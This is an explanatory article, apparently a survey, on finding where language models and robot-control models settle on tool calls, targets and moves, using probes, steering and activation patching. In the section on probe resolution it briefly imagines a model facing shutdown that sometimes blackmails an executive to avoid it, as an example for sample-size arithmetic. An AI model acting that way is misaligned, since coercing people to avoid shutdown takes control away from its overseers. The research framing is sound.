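# Locating coarse and fine choices inside neural networks

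## What coarse and fine choices are, and what it means to locate one

Mechanistic interpretability research explains the behaviour of neural networks by examining the numbers they compute between input and output. Some of this research studies networks that can take actions. A language model can call a tool, which is an outside program such as a weather service or a mail client. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Such a network has to determine whether to act, what kind of action to take and the action's exact target. Researchers look for the places inside the network where it determines each of these.

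Suppose a user asks a language model with three tools (find_weather, find_flights and send_email), "What is the weather in Tokyo?", and a robot is told to put the soup in the basket. In both cases, the network makes a series of choices, and it could have chosen differently at each one.

| Example | Question | Answer | Another possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather in Tokyo | Call a tool or answer in text? | call a tool | answer in text |
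| | Which family of tools? | look-up tools | mail tools |
| | Which tool? | find_weather | find_flights |
| | Which argument? | Tokyo | Oslo |
| Soup in the basket | Which kind of movement? | pick up | push |
| | Which object? | the soup can | the milk carton |
| | Which coordinates? | the middle of the can | a point near its rim |

A coarse choice is between kinds of action, such as whether to call a tool or answer in text, or whether to pick up an object or push it. A fine choice is between particular tools, objects, arguments or positions within one kind of action. A study's grain is how coarse or fine a distinction it tests. Grain is relative, since choosing which tool to call is finer than choosing whether to call one, but coarser than choosing which argument to give it. The claim that a model chooses its tool in the middle layers therefore means little without knowing which alternatives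 the researchers compared.

The rows are in logical order, but a network need not compute in that order. *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (2026) writes a tool call as a pair, a tool and its argument, which suggests two decisions. Some systems are designed to make the coarse and fine choices in separate places. *Chain-of-Tools* (2025) describes one with a "Tool Judge" module for whether to call a tool and a "Tool Retriever" for which tool to call. An ordinary language model has no such built-in division. Only experiments can show whether it first settles on calling something and then on find_weather, or goes straight to find_weather, in which case "call a tool" just follows.

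### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and VLAs usually contain transformers too. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a position in the sequence. At each position, the network keeps a vector called the residual stream, which is often several thousand numbers long. The network's layers run one after another, and each adds its output to that vector.

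Within a layer there are two modules. The attention module contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and bring information from the current and earlier positions into the current one. The feed-forward layer (many papers write MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) then works on each position by itself. In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the computation of layer $\ell$ as

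$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream as it arrives from the layer below. (The formulas leave out a rescaling step.) Since the modules only ever add, the state after any layer is a sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right),$$

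with $h_0$ for the vectors that stand for the input tokens themselves. What an early layer writes stays available to every later layer unless something cancels it. This is also why researchers can study a direction in the residual stream, that is, a fixed combination of its numbers. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) notes that such a direction is meaningful for the stream as a whole, even when it comes from the activity of one particular layer.

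After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. It turns these scores into probabilities for the next token, then either takes the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. It appends that token to the text and runs again.

So a model generates a tool call piece by piece. In Qwen3, a family of language models from Alibaba, a special marker token opens every call. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) could therefore reduce the coarse choice to whether that marker has the highest logit for the first generated token. The tool's name follows some tokens later, and the argument "Tokyo" comes after that. The last position of the prompt is an obvious place to look for the choice to call, but it is much less clear whether the state there already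 holds the argument.

A site is a place in a network where one can read or change a state: a layer, a token position, an attention head, a module, or a direction within a layer. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) defines localization as finding which parts of a network matter for a chosen behaviour, leaving aside what they compute. Its examples of sites range from a single neuron to a range of layers. The size of a site is distinct from how coarse or fine a choice is, though papers use "granularity" for both. For example, one direction in one layer could carry the coarse choice to call a tool, while the fine choice of exactly where to grasp the soup could depend on a dozen layers.

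### Readable, sufficient, necessary

A commitment is an internal state that fixes a later choice, so that changing the state changes the choice. A model's own report is poor evidence of a commitment. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses a guessing game in which the experimenter asks afterwards which number the model had chosen, and the model answers "7". The model's state was identical in all runs of the game up to that answer, so no run can have held a number that the others did not. The paper calls the error of treating the answer as proof of an earlier choice "deferred commitment". The same reasoning applies to the weather request. If a model calls a tool in six of ten runs on an identical prompt because the first token is drawn at random, then no hidden state before the draw distinguishes those six runs from the other four.

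Models do seem to form commitments before the visible text. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) collects earlier evidence of this. Its own experiments suppress or inject the internal signal for a decision, such as a tool call, to see how the model's written reasoning changes. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) finds that an agent's preference among actions sharpens gradually and typically settles well before its reasoning ends. A settled preference is only a candidate for a commitment until someone changes the state and gets a different action, as the definition requires.

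When a paper places a choice at layer 20, it may be making any of three claims. The first is that the choice is readable there, which researchers test with probes, small classifiers that predict a label from hidden states. The second is that changing the state there is sufficient to change the choice. Activation patching, which copies a state from one run into another, and steering, which adds a vector to a state, both test this. The third is that the site is necessary, meaning the choice fails without it. Ablation tests this by removing a part's contribution.

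Readability is the easiest to establish and the weakest. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), for instance, reports that a linear probe can predict from the hidden states, before the model generates anything, whether a task needs a tool. But the Tokyo prompt contains the word "weather", so any state that records the topic will predict find_weather, whether or not later layers use that state to choose. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain this limit using a model that refuses harmful requests. A successful probe shows that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but not that the layer computes it.

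An intervention gives stronger evidence, since it shows that changing the site changes the behaviour under the tested conditions. It does not show that the site is the only one, or that the choice ordinarily depends on it. The result is trivial at the last layer and the final position, because the next-token logits depend only on the state there. Copying that state from a run that calls a tool into a run that does not will always carry over the first token. Sufficiency is better evidence of where a choice arises when the site is early. More generally, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) notes that a late component can restore a behaviour on its own because it already contains the effect of everything upstream of it.

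*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) points out a different weakness of necessity. Even if removing a component does damage, that does not show what information the component carried. For example, a head that the model needs to write any well-formed sentence is also necessary for tool calls.

Neither sufficiency nor necessity implies the other, which Heimersheim and Nanda explain with two logic gates. In an AND gate, the model might call find_weather only if one head detects that the user wants current information and another detects that a weather tool is on the list. Removing either head stops the call, so both are necessary, but restoring just one in a run that lacks both does not produce it. In an OR gate, two heads might each pass on the word "weather", with either one enough to produce the call. Restoring one head is then sufficient, but removing one changes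 nothing because the other still produces the call, so a researcher who only removed heads one at a time would miss both.

The survey by Barez and colleagues turns two of the claims into scores. Let $M$ be the model's average performance on the behaviour and $S$ the site. Then

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(\text{with } S \text{ replaced})}{M(\text{intact})}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(\text{with all but } S \text{ replaced})}{M(\text{intact})},$$

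where "replaced" means that uninformative reference values stand in for the real ones. If a model picks the right tool for 80 of 100 requests, and for 20 once the researcher replaces $S$, the necessity score is 1 − 20/80, or 0.75.

This sufficiency score is strict because $S$ has to produce the behaviour with the rest of the network disabled. An appendix to the same survey describes a milder test, which leaves everything downstream of $S$ working normally. The network runs on an input that lacks the relevant information, but with the state of $S$ copied in from an input that has it, and the test is whether the behaviour appears. Most studies of tool calls and robots that claim sufficiency mean something close to this milder test. Gong and colleagues, for example, add a vector to one hidden state and measure how much the marker's logit rises. They divide that rise by the ordinary difference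 in the logit between prompts that lead to a call and prompts that do not. This ratio can be near 1 even if the strict score is low.

### How the inputs and the score set the grain

Experiments that copy states between runs, and most that add vectors, start from a contrast pair, which is two inputs that differ in one respect and lead to different choices. The pair limits what the experiment can find. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a researcher copies states between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". The experiment will find parts that handle the person but miss any part that makes the answer a country, since that part does the same thing in both runs.

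For the weather request, each row of the table needs its own pair of prompts. Comparing Tokyo with Oslo can reveal where the model keeps the argument, but not the choice to call a tool, because the model calls one in both runs. Comparing the weather question with a request for a poem does change whether the model calls a tool, but it also changes the topic, the tool and the argument, so a site found this way might belong to any of these changes. Gong and colleagues avoid much of this problem by changing only the verb of a programming request, for example from "write" to "discuss", while keeping the task and the available tool the same. Their pairs isolate the choice to call a tool, and for the same reason cannot reveal the choice of which tool to call.

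Locating a choice is harder in robot tasks, because the scene alone may reveal the task. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) tests a VLA on LIBERO, a benchmark of robot tasks. In one part of LIBERO, a single scene allows ten different goals, so only the instruction identifies the goal. In another, each target object appears with its own arrangement of other objects. When the researchers replaced the instruction there with one for a different task, the robot still carried out the scene's usual task in 97 to 100% of episodes. Changing only the noun in those scenes would therefore have hardly any effect on which object the robot chose, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network has no state that determines the choice. Joshi and colleagues compare this kind of limit to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but respond differently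 to a magnet.

How researchers score the output matters as much. Suppose the three-tool model normally calls send_email for each of ten requests, and a researcher changes a hidden state to try to make it call find_flights instead. The model now calls find_flights four times, find_weather five times and send_email once. Scoring only the first word of the name gives nine successes, because both look-up tools begin with "find", while scoring the whole name gives four. The first-word score fairly measures how often the change moved the choice between families of tools, but it badly overstates control over the choice of tool. For requests that normally lead to find_weather, the first-word score would be useless, since it would give ten successes out of ten even if the researcher changed nothing.

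Real tool lists have this problem. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of fifteen tools, four of which have names that begin with "get", and for its main results it counts a switch only if the full name matches. Arguments need a separate score. RoTBench, a tool-use benchmark described in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), checks whether a model has identified the right parameters only if it has already selected the right tool, so an error in the coarser choice isn't counted as an error in the finer one.

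Scores also differ in how they treat partial effects. A count of changed calls misses any effect too small to make the new token overtake the old one. Probabilities distort the size of a change. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. They generally prefer the difference between the logits of two named answers. This measure works when the answers are tokens, and the result depends on which two answers the researcher chose.

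A VLA that outputs movements as continuous numbers has no such pair of tokens. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) separate what to do from which object to use in the input, by changing verbs, nouns and direction words in a robot's instruction. They then measure how far the predicted movement departs from the original demonstration. A large departure after a change of noun shows that the noun affects the movement, but not whether the arm now heads for the newly named object or just goes off course. Wulff and Cangelosi therefore claim to show where language influences the action, not that the model interprets it correctly.

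## Reading choices from hidden states with probes

Researchers usually test whether a choice is readable at a site by training a probe on hidden states recorded there. The network stays unchanged.

### Training a probe at each layer

For the coarse choice between calling a tool and answering in text, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on a large set of requests. Label a request $y_i = 1$ if the model called a tool and $y_i = 0$ if it answered in text.
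2. Pick a token position, such as the last token of the prompt, and save the residual stream there after every layer.
3. Set some of the requests aside for testing.
4. Fit a separate probe for each layer on the remaining requests.
5. Score each probe on the test requests and plot the scores against the layers.

The most common probe is logistic regression. From the state $h_{\ell,i}$ after layer $\ell$, it estimates the probability that request $i$ leads to a call:

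$$\hat p_i = \sigma(w_\ell^\top h_{\ell,i} + b_\ell), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Fitting means finding the weights $w_\ell$ and the offset $b_\ell$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,y_i \log \hat p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-\hat p_i)\,\right],$$

usually with a penalty on large weights. Since $w_\ell$ has one number for each number in the residual stream, it is a direction in that stream, and the probe measures how far each state lies along it. For a choice among $K$ tools, the probe has one weight vector per tool and turns the $K$ results into probabilities that add up to 1.

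Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is easy to misread when one choice is much more common than the other. Many studies therefore report the AUROC, which is the probability that a random request from the "call" group gets a higher score than a random request from the "text" group. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With several classes, researchers often use macro-F1, which gives each class a score that penalizes missed cases and false alarms, then averages the scores with equal weight.

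Suppose the accuracy is 55% at layer 4, 70% at layer 12 and 92% at layer 20, and then stays level. A linear classifier can then read the choice well from about layer 20, but this does not show that layer 20 makes the choice. Layer 12 may already hold the same information in a form that no single linear boundary can separate, and the layers in between may only rearrange it. It is also unsurprising that accuracy stays level after layer 20, since later layers only add to the residual stream.

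### Controls for a probe's score

A linear probe can fit labels that have nothing to do with the network. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, has 2,880 numbers in its residual stream. A linear probe with that many weights and an offset can perfectly separate almost any set of up to 2,881 examples, whatever their labels. Probes should therefore be judged on held-out examples, and their scores there should be compared with baselines.

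The simplest comparison uses shuffled labels. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels among the examples, retrains the probe, and repeats this many times. If the real score is no higher than most of the shuffled ones, there is no evidence that the state carries the choice. Because shuffling destroys every relation between state and label, a real score above the shuffled ones shows only that some relation exists.

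Control tasks are a stricter test. Hewitt and Liang introduced them in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) for probes that read grammatical categories. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task. In a study of tool calls, the control task might give each tool a random label. A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 93% on the control task may just have memorised a label for each tool.

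A third comparison gives a classifier the input text and no hidden states, since a single word such as "weather" may be enough to predict the tool. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) shows how much the text can matter. Mehta and Datta ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions that required searching for documents. When the hidden states at the fourth step were more alike across the ten runs, the runs also varied less in length (a correlation of −0.35). But the similarity of the retrieved texts predicted this variation better (−0.63), and after controlling for it, they found that the hidden states added nothing detectable. They measured similarity between states for this result rather than training a probe, but the same problem applies to probes. Even a probe that beats a word-count classifier may not be finding information beyond the text, because a powerful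 enough text classifier could always match it when the probe reads the state before the first random draw, which the text entirely determines.

Testing many layers also produces false positives. With 48 layers and a 5% threshold, two or three layers would pass on average even if none held the information. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Mehta and Datta scanned 55 combinations of five steps and eleven layers, so they needed a p-value below about 0.0009, and their main result had a p-value of 0.0003. Alternatively, a researcher can record the best score over all layers in each shuffled run and compare the real best score with those shuffled scores. Without a correction like these, the best layer's score is partly luck, because the researcher chose that layer for its score.

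### Whether to call a tool, and how risky the call is

*Therefore I am. I Think* uses probes to read the coarse choice in two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which write out their reasoning before they act. The researchers trained a logistic probe at roughly every fourth layer and at nine token positions, from just before the reasoning to just after it. They took requests from When2Call, a benchmark on when to call a tool, and from two parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, one where the listed tools fit the request and one where they don't.

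Before the models had written any reasoning, probes on the best layer reached an AUROC above 0.90 for all four pairings of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 for three of them. The strongest probes were in the middle to late layers.

A text-only classifier might do well on these benchmarks too. Some When2Call requests come with an empty list of tools, and a classifier could get those right just by checking for an empty list. In the BFCL set, requests that need a tool come from a different collection than requests that don't, so any difference in style between the collections would help a probe. The probe could be detecting whether the tools fit the request, a fact about the prompt that a model may use in choosing.

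The steering experiments in the same paper give some evidence that the models do use it. The researchers took the average pre-reasoning state for requests that led to a call, subtracted the average for requests that did not, and added or subtracted the resulting vector. Each figure below is the share of 100 held-out requests that switched at the greatest strength tested with reasoning on.

| Model and benchmark | From text to a call | From a call to text |
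|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 53% | 26% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 21% | 11% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 79% | 58% |

A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no choices, so the effect did not come just from disturbing the model. But the researchers applied the vector both while the model was reading the prompt and while it was writing its reasoning. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the direction affects the choice than that the state before the reasoning fixes it.

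Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, probe longer tasks in which an agent must consider a tool call at every step. They average the hidden states of GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3 27B over the last 32 tokens before each action. They then pass the averages through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separately trained network that re-expresses a hidden state as a long list of features, most of them zero. One linear probe uses these features to predict whether the step needs a tool, and another predicts whether the call is low, medium or high risk. For comparison, they also train probes on the raw states.

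| Accuracy on held-out steps | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Need for a tool, SAE features | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Need for a tool, raw states | 81.8% | 81.0% |
| Risk of the call, SAE features | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Risk of the call, raw states | 94.0% | 96.3% |

Overall accuracy makes the risk probes look better than they are, because most calls in the data are low risk. A rule that always answered "low" would be right 88.8% and 86.7% of the time on the steps used for the SAE probes. On GPT-OSS-20B, the SAE probe correctly classified 818 of 876 low-risk calls, 49 of 69 high-risk calls and only 24 of 42 medium-risk calls. A probe on the raw states does better on this model, with a macro-F1 of 0.80 against 0.70 for the SAE features. Tatsat and Shater keep the SAE version because a person can inspect its features.

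They also argue that both models encode the decision late. Of the twenty features that mattered most for tool need in GPT-OSS-20B, 13 came from layer 23, the deepest layer they read, and none from layers 3 or 7. This count shows where the most useful features are, but unlike an accuracy-by-layer curve, it doesn't show where the information first becomes readable. Their probe selected from the features of all layers at once, so if layer 11 held the same information slightly less cleanly, the probe could select features from layer 23 instead.

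The tool-need probe's labels come from the reference solution and record whether a step required a tool. GPT-OSS-20B failed to call a tool on 34.2% of the steps that required one, and the probe flagged about three-quarters of those failures. This is useful for monitoring, but it means the probe often predicts "tool" when the model chooses not to call one. The probe detects the need for a tool rather than the model's choice, and a researcher trying to locate that choice would need the cases where the two differ.

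### Positions and plans in a grid world

A finer test is to probe for where things are and which moves come next. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move through mazes of 7×7 to 15×15 cells to reach a goal square. The prompt showed the whole grid as text, with one token per cell, and the model moved up, down, left or right one step at a time.

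They saved the states of three tokens just before the reasoning and three just after it, at layers 7, 15 and 23. The probe received a state and the coordinates of one cell, and classified that cell as the agent, the goal, a wall, open floor or padding outside the grid. Running it on every cell produced a map. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 units classified about 70% of cells correctly. Its best result was 75.7% on 11×11 grids, where a linear probe reached 39.1%.

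Arghal and colleagues conclude from this gap that the model stores the map non-linearly. The gap is weak evidence for that, because a linear probe cannot produce such a map. Its score for each class is the sum of one term from the state and one from the coordinates. If "open" scores higher than "agent" in the cells to the left and right of the agent, then by linearity it also scores higher in the cell between them. The linear probe would therefore fail on an agent standing in open floor even if the model stored the coordinates perfectly linearly.

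The non-linear probe found the right neighbourhood more often than the exact cell. It correctly labelled the goal's cell in 83 to 99% of cases, depending on grid size, and the agent's in 72 to 100%, but it also gave several nearby cells the same labels. When Arghal and colleagues kept only the most likely cell, accuracy fell steadily as grids grew, though the average error stayed below two steps even on 15×15 grids. The probe recovered walls less well.

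*The belief-action gap in language model agents* repeats the position test with the same model on a fixed 9×9 grid that contains a key and a locked door. There the loss of precision is easy to see, because the same states answer questions of different grain:

| What the probe had to read | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent have the key? | 100.0% | 89.5% |
| Is the door open? | 100.0% | 88.6% |
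| Which cell is the agent in, to within one step? | 95.5% | 60.8% |
| Exactly which cell is the agent in? | 34.8% | 13.1% |

A random guess among the 39 walkable cells would name the exact cell about 2.6% of the time, so even 13.1% is well above chance. Both studies find that reasoning makes the map harder to read. In the mazes of varying size, overall accuracy fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after.

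However, the prompt supplies the positions, and the model doesn't choose them. To read choices, Arghal and colleagues trained a different probe, a small transformer that predicts the next ten moves from the same three tokens. It outputs all ten at once so it can't use its earlier predictions to fill in later ones. They trained it on 3,000 trajectories and tested it on 300. The two-layer version did best overall. It predicted the next move correctly in 41.5% of cases before the reasoning and 66.5% after, compared with 25% for random guessing.

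The states after the reasoning gave better predictions for the first four moves, but the states before it were better from the fifth move on. Accuracy on these longer plans was low. Before the reasoning, the probe got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases and the first seven in 3.8%, or about 11 of the 300 test trajectories. Random guessing would get five in a row about 0.1% of the time, but that is a very weak baseline. Routes through a maze often repeat a direction, so guessing "right" five times in a row would succeed more often than making five independent guesses. The fair comparison for long plans is a decoder that predicts moves from the common routes without using hidden states.

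Reasoning seems to reduce the information about the scene and increase the information about the next move. It is less certain that the model acts on the map decoded by the probe. On average, 57.9% of its mistaken moves were correct on the decoded map. But in an open grid, two of the four directions usually lead toward the goal, so a fair number of matches would occur by chance. In a preliminary test, copying states between runs at a single layer did not change the moves.

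### Planned moves in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in simulator. It is a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the 8×8 board and updates them three times before each move.

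This layout let the researchers probe individual squares. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each prediction had five possible values, the four directions and "never". The smallest probe used only the square's 32 numbers and so had just 160 weights, which limited how much it could memorise. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others.

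Most squares have no future visit or push, so a probe could score high accuracy by always answering "never". Bush and colleagues therefore used macro-F1. They also trained the same kind of probe on the board itself as an input-only baseline, and the probes on hidden states did far better. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the probes' input improved the baseline a lot but hardly helped the probes on hidden states. This suggests that the plan for a square is encoded in the hidden state at that square.

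When the decoded arrows are plotted over the whole board, they tend to form routes from boxes to targets, though some routes have gaps. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before its first move, the decoded plans matched its later play better with each internal update. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) trains similar square-by-square probes on levels that a greedy player can't solve, and leaves out the first five steps of each game because the plan is still forming then.

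Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the information the probes read. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's weight vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route. They used random vectors of similar length as a control. The table gives the success rates on 200 levels for the player's route and 200 for a box's route.

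| Layer changed | Player's route | Same, random vectors | Box's route | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors sometimes worked, and their results varied widely between sets, but the probe vectors did much better in every layer. Changing the network's plan therefore changes its play, which makes the plan a commitment as well as something probes can read. The intervention confirms this in less detail than the probes provide, because the probes distinguish five answers on each of 64 squares, while the behavioural test records only which of two routes the network took.

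### When a choice becomes readable during reasoning

A model that reasons in writing may settle on a choice anywhere between the prompt and the last word. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* measures when this happens without using a probe. The researchers cut the model's reasoning off at 98,310 points across 1,276 decisions, made it answer immediately with one of four moves, and recorded the probability of each move. The move that the model would eventually make had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the final quarter.

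The paper defines "action commitment" as the earliest point after which the preferred move no longer changes, which came at a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning. Before that, the preferred move changed six times on average. In the 753 decisions where the researchers could find a sentence announcing the move, the preference had almost always settled before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens. The probabilities rose in nearly the same way at points before the model had named any move as its decision, so the model wasn't just repeating a move it had already written down.

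An added sentence can still change a settled preference. At 201 points, the researchers inserted a sentence asserting that the second most likely move was correct. The model switched every time when the leading move had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when the probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of all cases tested. The paper's term "commitment" therefore means that a preference is stable as long as the text continues normally.

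Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, use a similar measure for yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even. At each point in the response they compute

$$\delta = \log P(\text{yes} \mid \text{text so far}) - \log P(\text{no} \mid \text{text so far})$$

from the model's own probabilities for complete answers. The preference counts as settled once it favours the eventual answer with $|\delta| \ge 2$, a probability of about 0.88, and no longer changes sides. With their standard prompt, Qwen3-4B stated its answer after 43 tokens on average and had settled about 17 tokens before that. On another task, which asked whether one sum was larger than another, it also settled on some answers that turned out to be wrong, so the measure tracks what the model will say and not whether it is right.

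The probes in *Therefore I am. I Think* could predict earlier, before the reasoning began, whether the model would call a tool. Their accuracy fell sharply about 5% of the way through the reasoning but was almost perfect by the end. The predictions from before the reasoning and at its end agreed in more than 80% of cases. Two unrelated probes would agree about half the time if tool calls and text answers were equally common.

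These studies can't show that models settle coarse choices early and fine choices late, because they differ in model, task and method as well as in how coarse the choice is. The prompt often makes it clear whether a request needs a tool, whereas a model has to work out the next step in a maze. A fair comparison would use one model on one task and measure both when it decides to call a tool and when it chooses the argument.

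### What limits a probe's resolution

Finer choices have more options, and each option needs its own examples. If half of 600 requests lead to a tool call, a researcher has 300 examples for each side of "call or text", an average of 20 for each of fifteen tools, and perhaps one or two for each city that could be an argument. A linear probe also has a separate weight vector for every class, so the number of weights grows as the examples per class shrink. When there are few examples per tool, a researcher can compare a hidden state with the average state for each tool rather than train a linear probe.

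A probe's score is imprecise when a class has few examples. In *Beyond the Black Box*, the probe classified 24 of 42 medium-risk calls correctly, or 57%, with a 95% interval of about 42 to 72%. Its score for low-risk calls, based on 876 examples, is uncertain by less than two percentage points. A lower score for the rare class may reflect too little training data as much as anything about the model.

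Sample size also limits what a null result means. Imagine a simulated office in which a model learns that it faces shutdown and that it could blackmail an executive to prevent this. On the same prompt it sometimes does so and sometimes holds back, and a researcher collects 180 runs, 90 of each kind. Because the prompt is identical, the probe has to read a position in the reasoning, after the runs have diverged. If the states there held no information about the choice, the AUROC would scatter around 0.5 with a standard error of

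$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1 n_0}} = \sqrt{\frac{181}{12\cdot 90\cdot 90}} \approx 0.043.$$

A single probe would then need an AUROC of about 0.58 to pass the 5% threshold, or about 0.64 with a Bonferroni correction for 48 layers. If the true AUROC were 0.60, the experiment would usually find nothing, even though the choice was somewhat readable. Such a null result rules out a strong linear signal at that position, but not a weak one. Mehta and Datta calculate that their 94 usable questions gave them an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.29 or stronger. Among the 44 hard questions, they found a correlation of only −0.02, which is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.32 to 0.28.

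More data doesn't help when two labels always occur together. If the soup can is always on the left in the training scenes, probes for "soup" and "left" are trained on identical labels, and their scores can't show which of the two the network represents. The risk labels in *Beyond the Black Box* have a similar problem. Tatsat and Shater assigned them by keyword, and only 21 distinct tools in their data counted as high risk, many of them for passwords, accounts and messages, so a probe could score well by recognising those subjects. On Gemma 3 27B, the strongest features for risk did concern passwords and logins. When the researchers applied the SAE probes to BFCL, which has different tools, agreement with the risk labels fell to 46.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 43.7% for Gemma.

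The remedy is to separate the labels in the data, by putting the soup on the right in half of the scenes or by testing the probe on combinations left out of training. Zhang and colleagues did something similar with the wording of their prompts. Linear probes trained and tested on the same wording recovered $\delta$ with correlations of about 0.93 to 0.96. One probe trained on several wordings together also did well, but probes did worse on wordings left out of their training. The model represented $\delta$ under every wording, but along somewhat different directions, so a probe that fails on new prompts may be missing a choice that the model still represents.

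## Copying states between runs to find the decision to call a tool

Activation patching replaces a hidden state and runs the rest of the network from the replacement. Unlike a probe, this can show whether later layers use the state.

### How activation patching works

The method needs a contrast pair and, as *PatchLens* (2026) describes it, three passes through the model. In the main study of tool calls, Gong and colleagues ask Qwen3-8B either to write or to discuss the body of a function, and offer a tool for writing files in both cases. The "write" prompt leads to a tool call and the "discuss" prompt to an answer in text. The procedure is:

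1. Run the model on the "write" prompt and save the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. Run it on the "discuss" prompt and record the logits for the first generated token.
3. Run it on the "discuss" prompt again, but at one layer and one position replace the state with the one saved from the "write" prompt.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from the text answer toward the call.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other layers and positions.

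If $x^{w}$ is the "write" prompt, $x^{d}$ the "discuss" prompt and $q$ the chosen position, the states after the replacement at layer $\ell$ are

$$\tilde h_j^{(\ell)}(x^{d}) = \begin{cases} h_q^{(\ell)}(x^{w}) & \text{if } j = q,\\ h_j^{(\ell)}(x^{d}) & \text{if } j \neq q.\end{cases}$$

The result depends on how the second prompt is made. Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared two methods in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. One replaces the key words with similar words of the same number of tokens, so the positions in both prompts line up. The other adds random noise to the vectors that represent the key words. When GPT-2 XL completed facts such as the city of the Eiffel Tower, the strongest effect in the feed-forward layers was two to five times higher with noise than with replaced words. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that didn't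 occur in training. In a task where GPT-2 small had to choose between two names, certain attention heads normally gave the right name 0.58 of their attention. With noise, they gave the two names almost equal attention, 0.26 and 0.21. When a name was replaced instead, the heads kept their usual pattern, with the two names' roles exchanged.

Patching a state from the "write" run into the "discuss" run tests whether that state is enough to restore the call. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising. Patching in the opposite direction, which they call noising, tests whether replacing the state disrupts the call.

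When two heads are both necessary, as in an AND gate, restoring only one leaves the output unchanged. *PatchLens* would wrongly take this as a sign that the relevant information lies elsewhere. Disrupting a component can also make it look less important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backup components compensated for about 70% of the disrupted component's effect.

### Why the score matters

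Zhang and Nanda also recommend the logit difference ($LD$, right answer minus wrong). They scale it so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it fully restored the answer:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Here "clean" is the run with the right answer and "corrupted" the run on the altered prompt.

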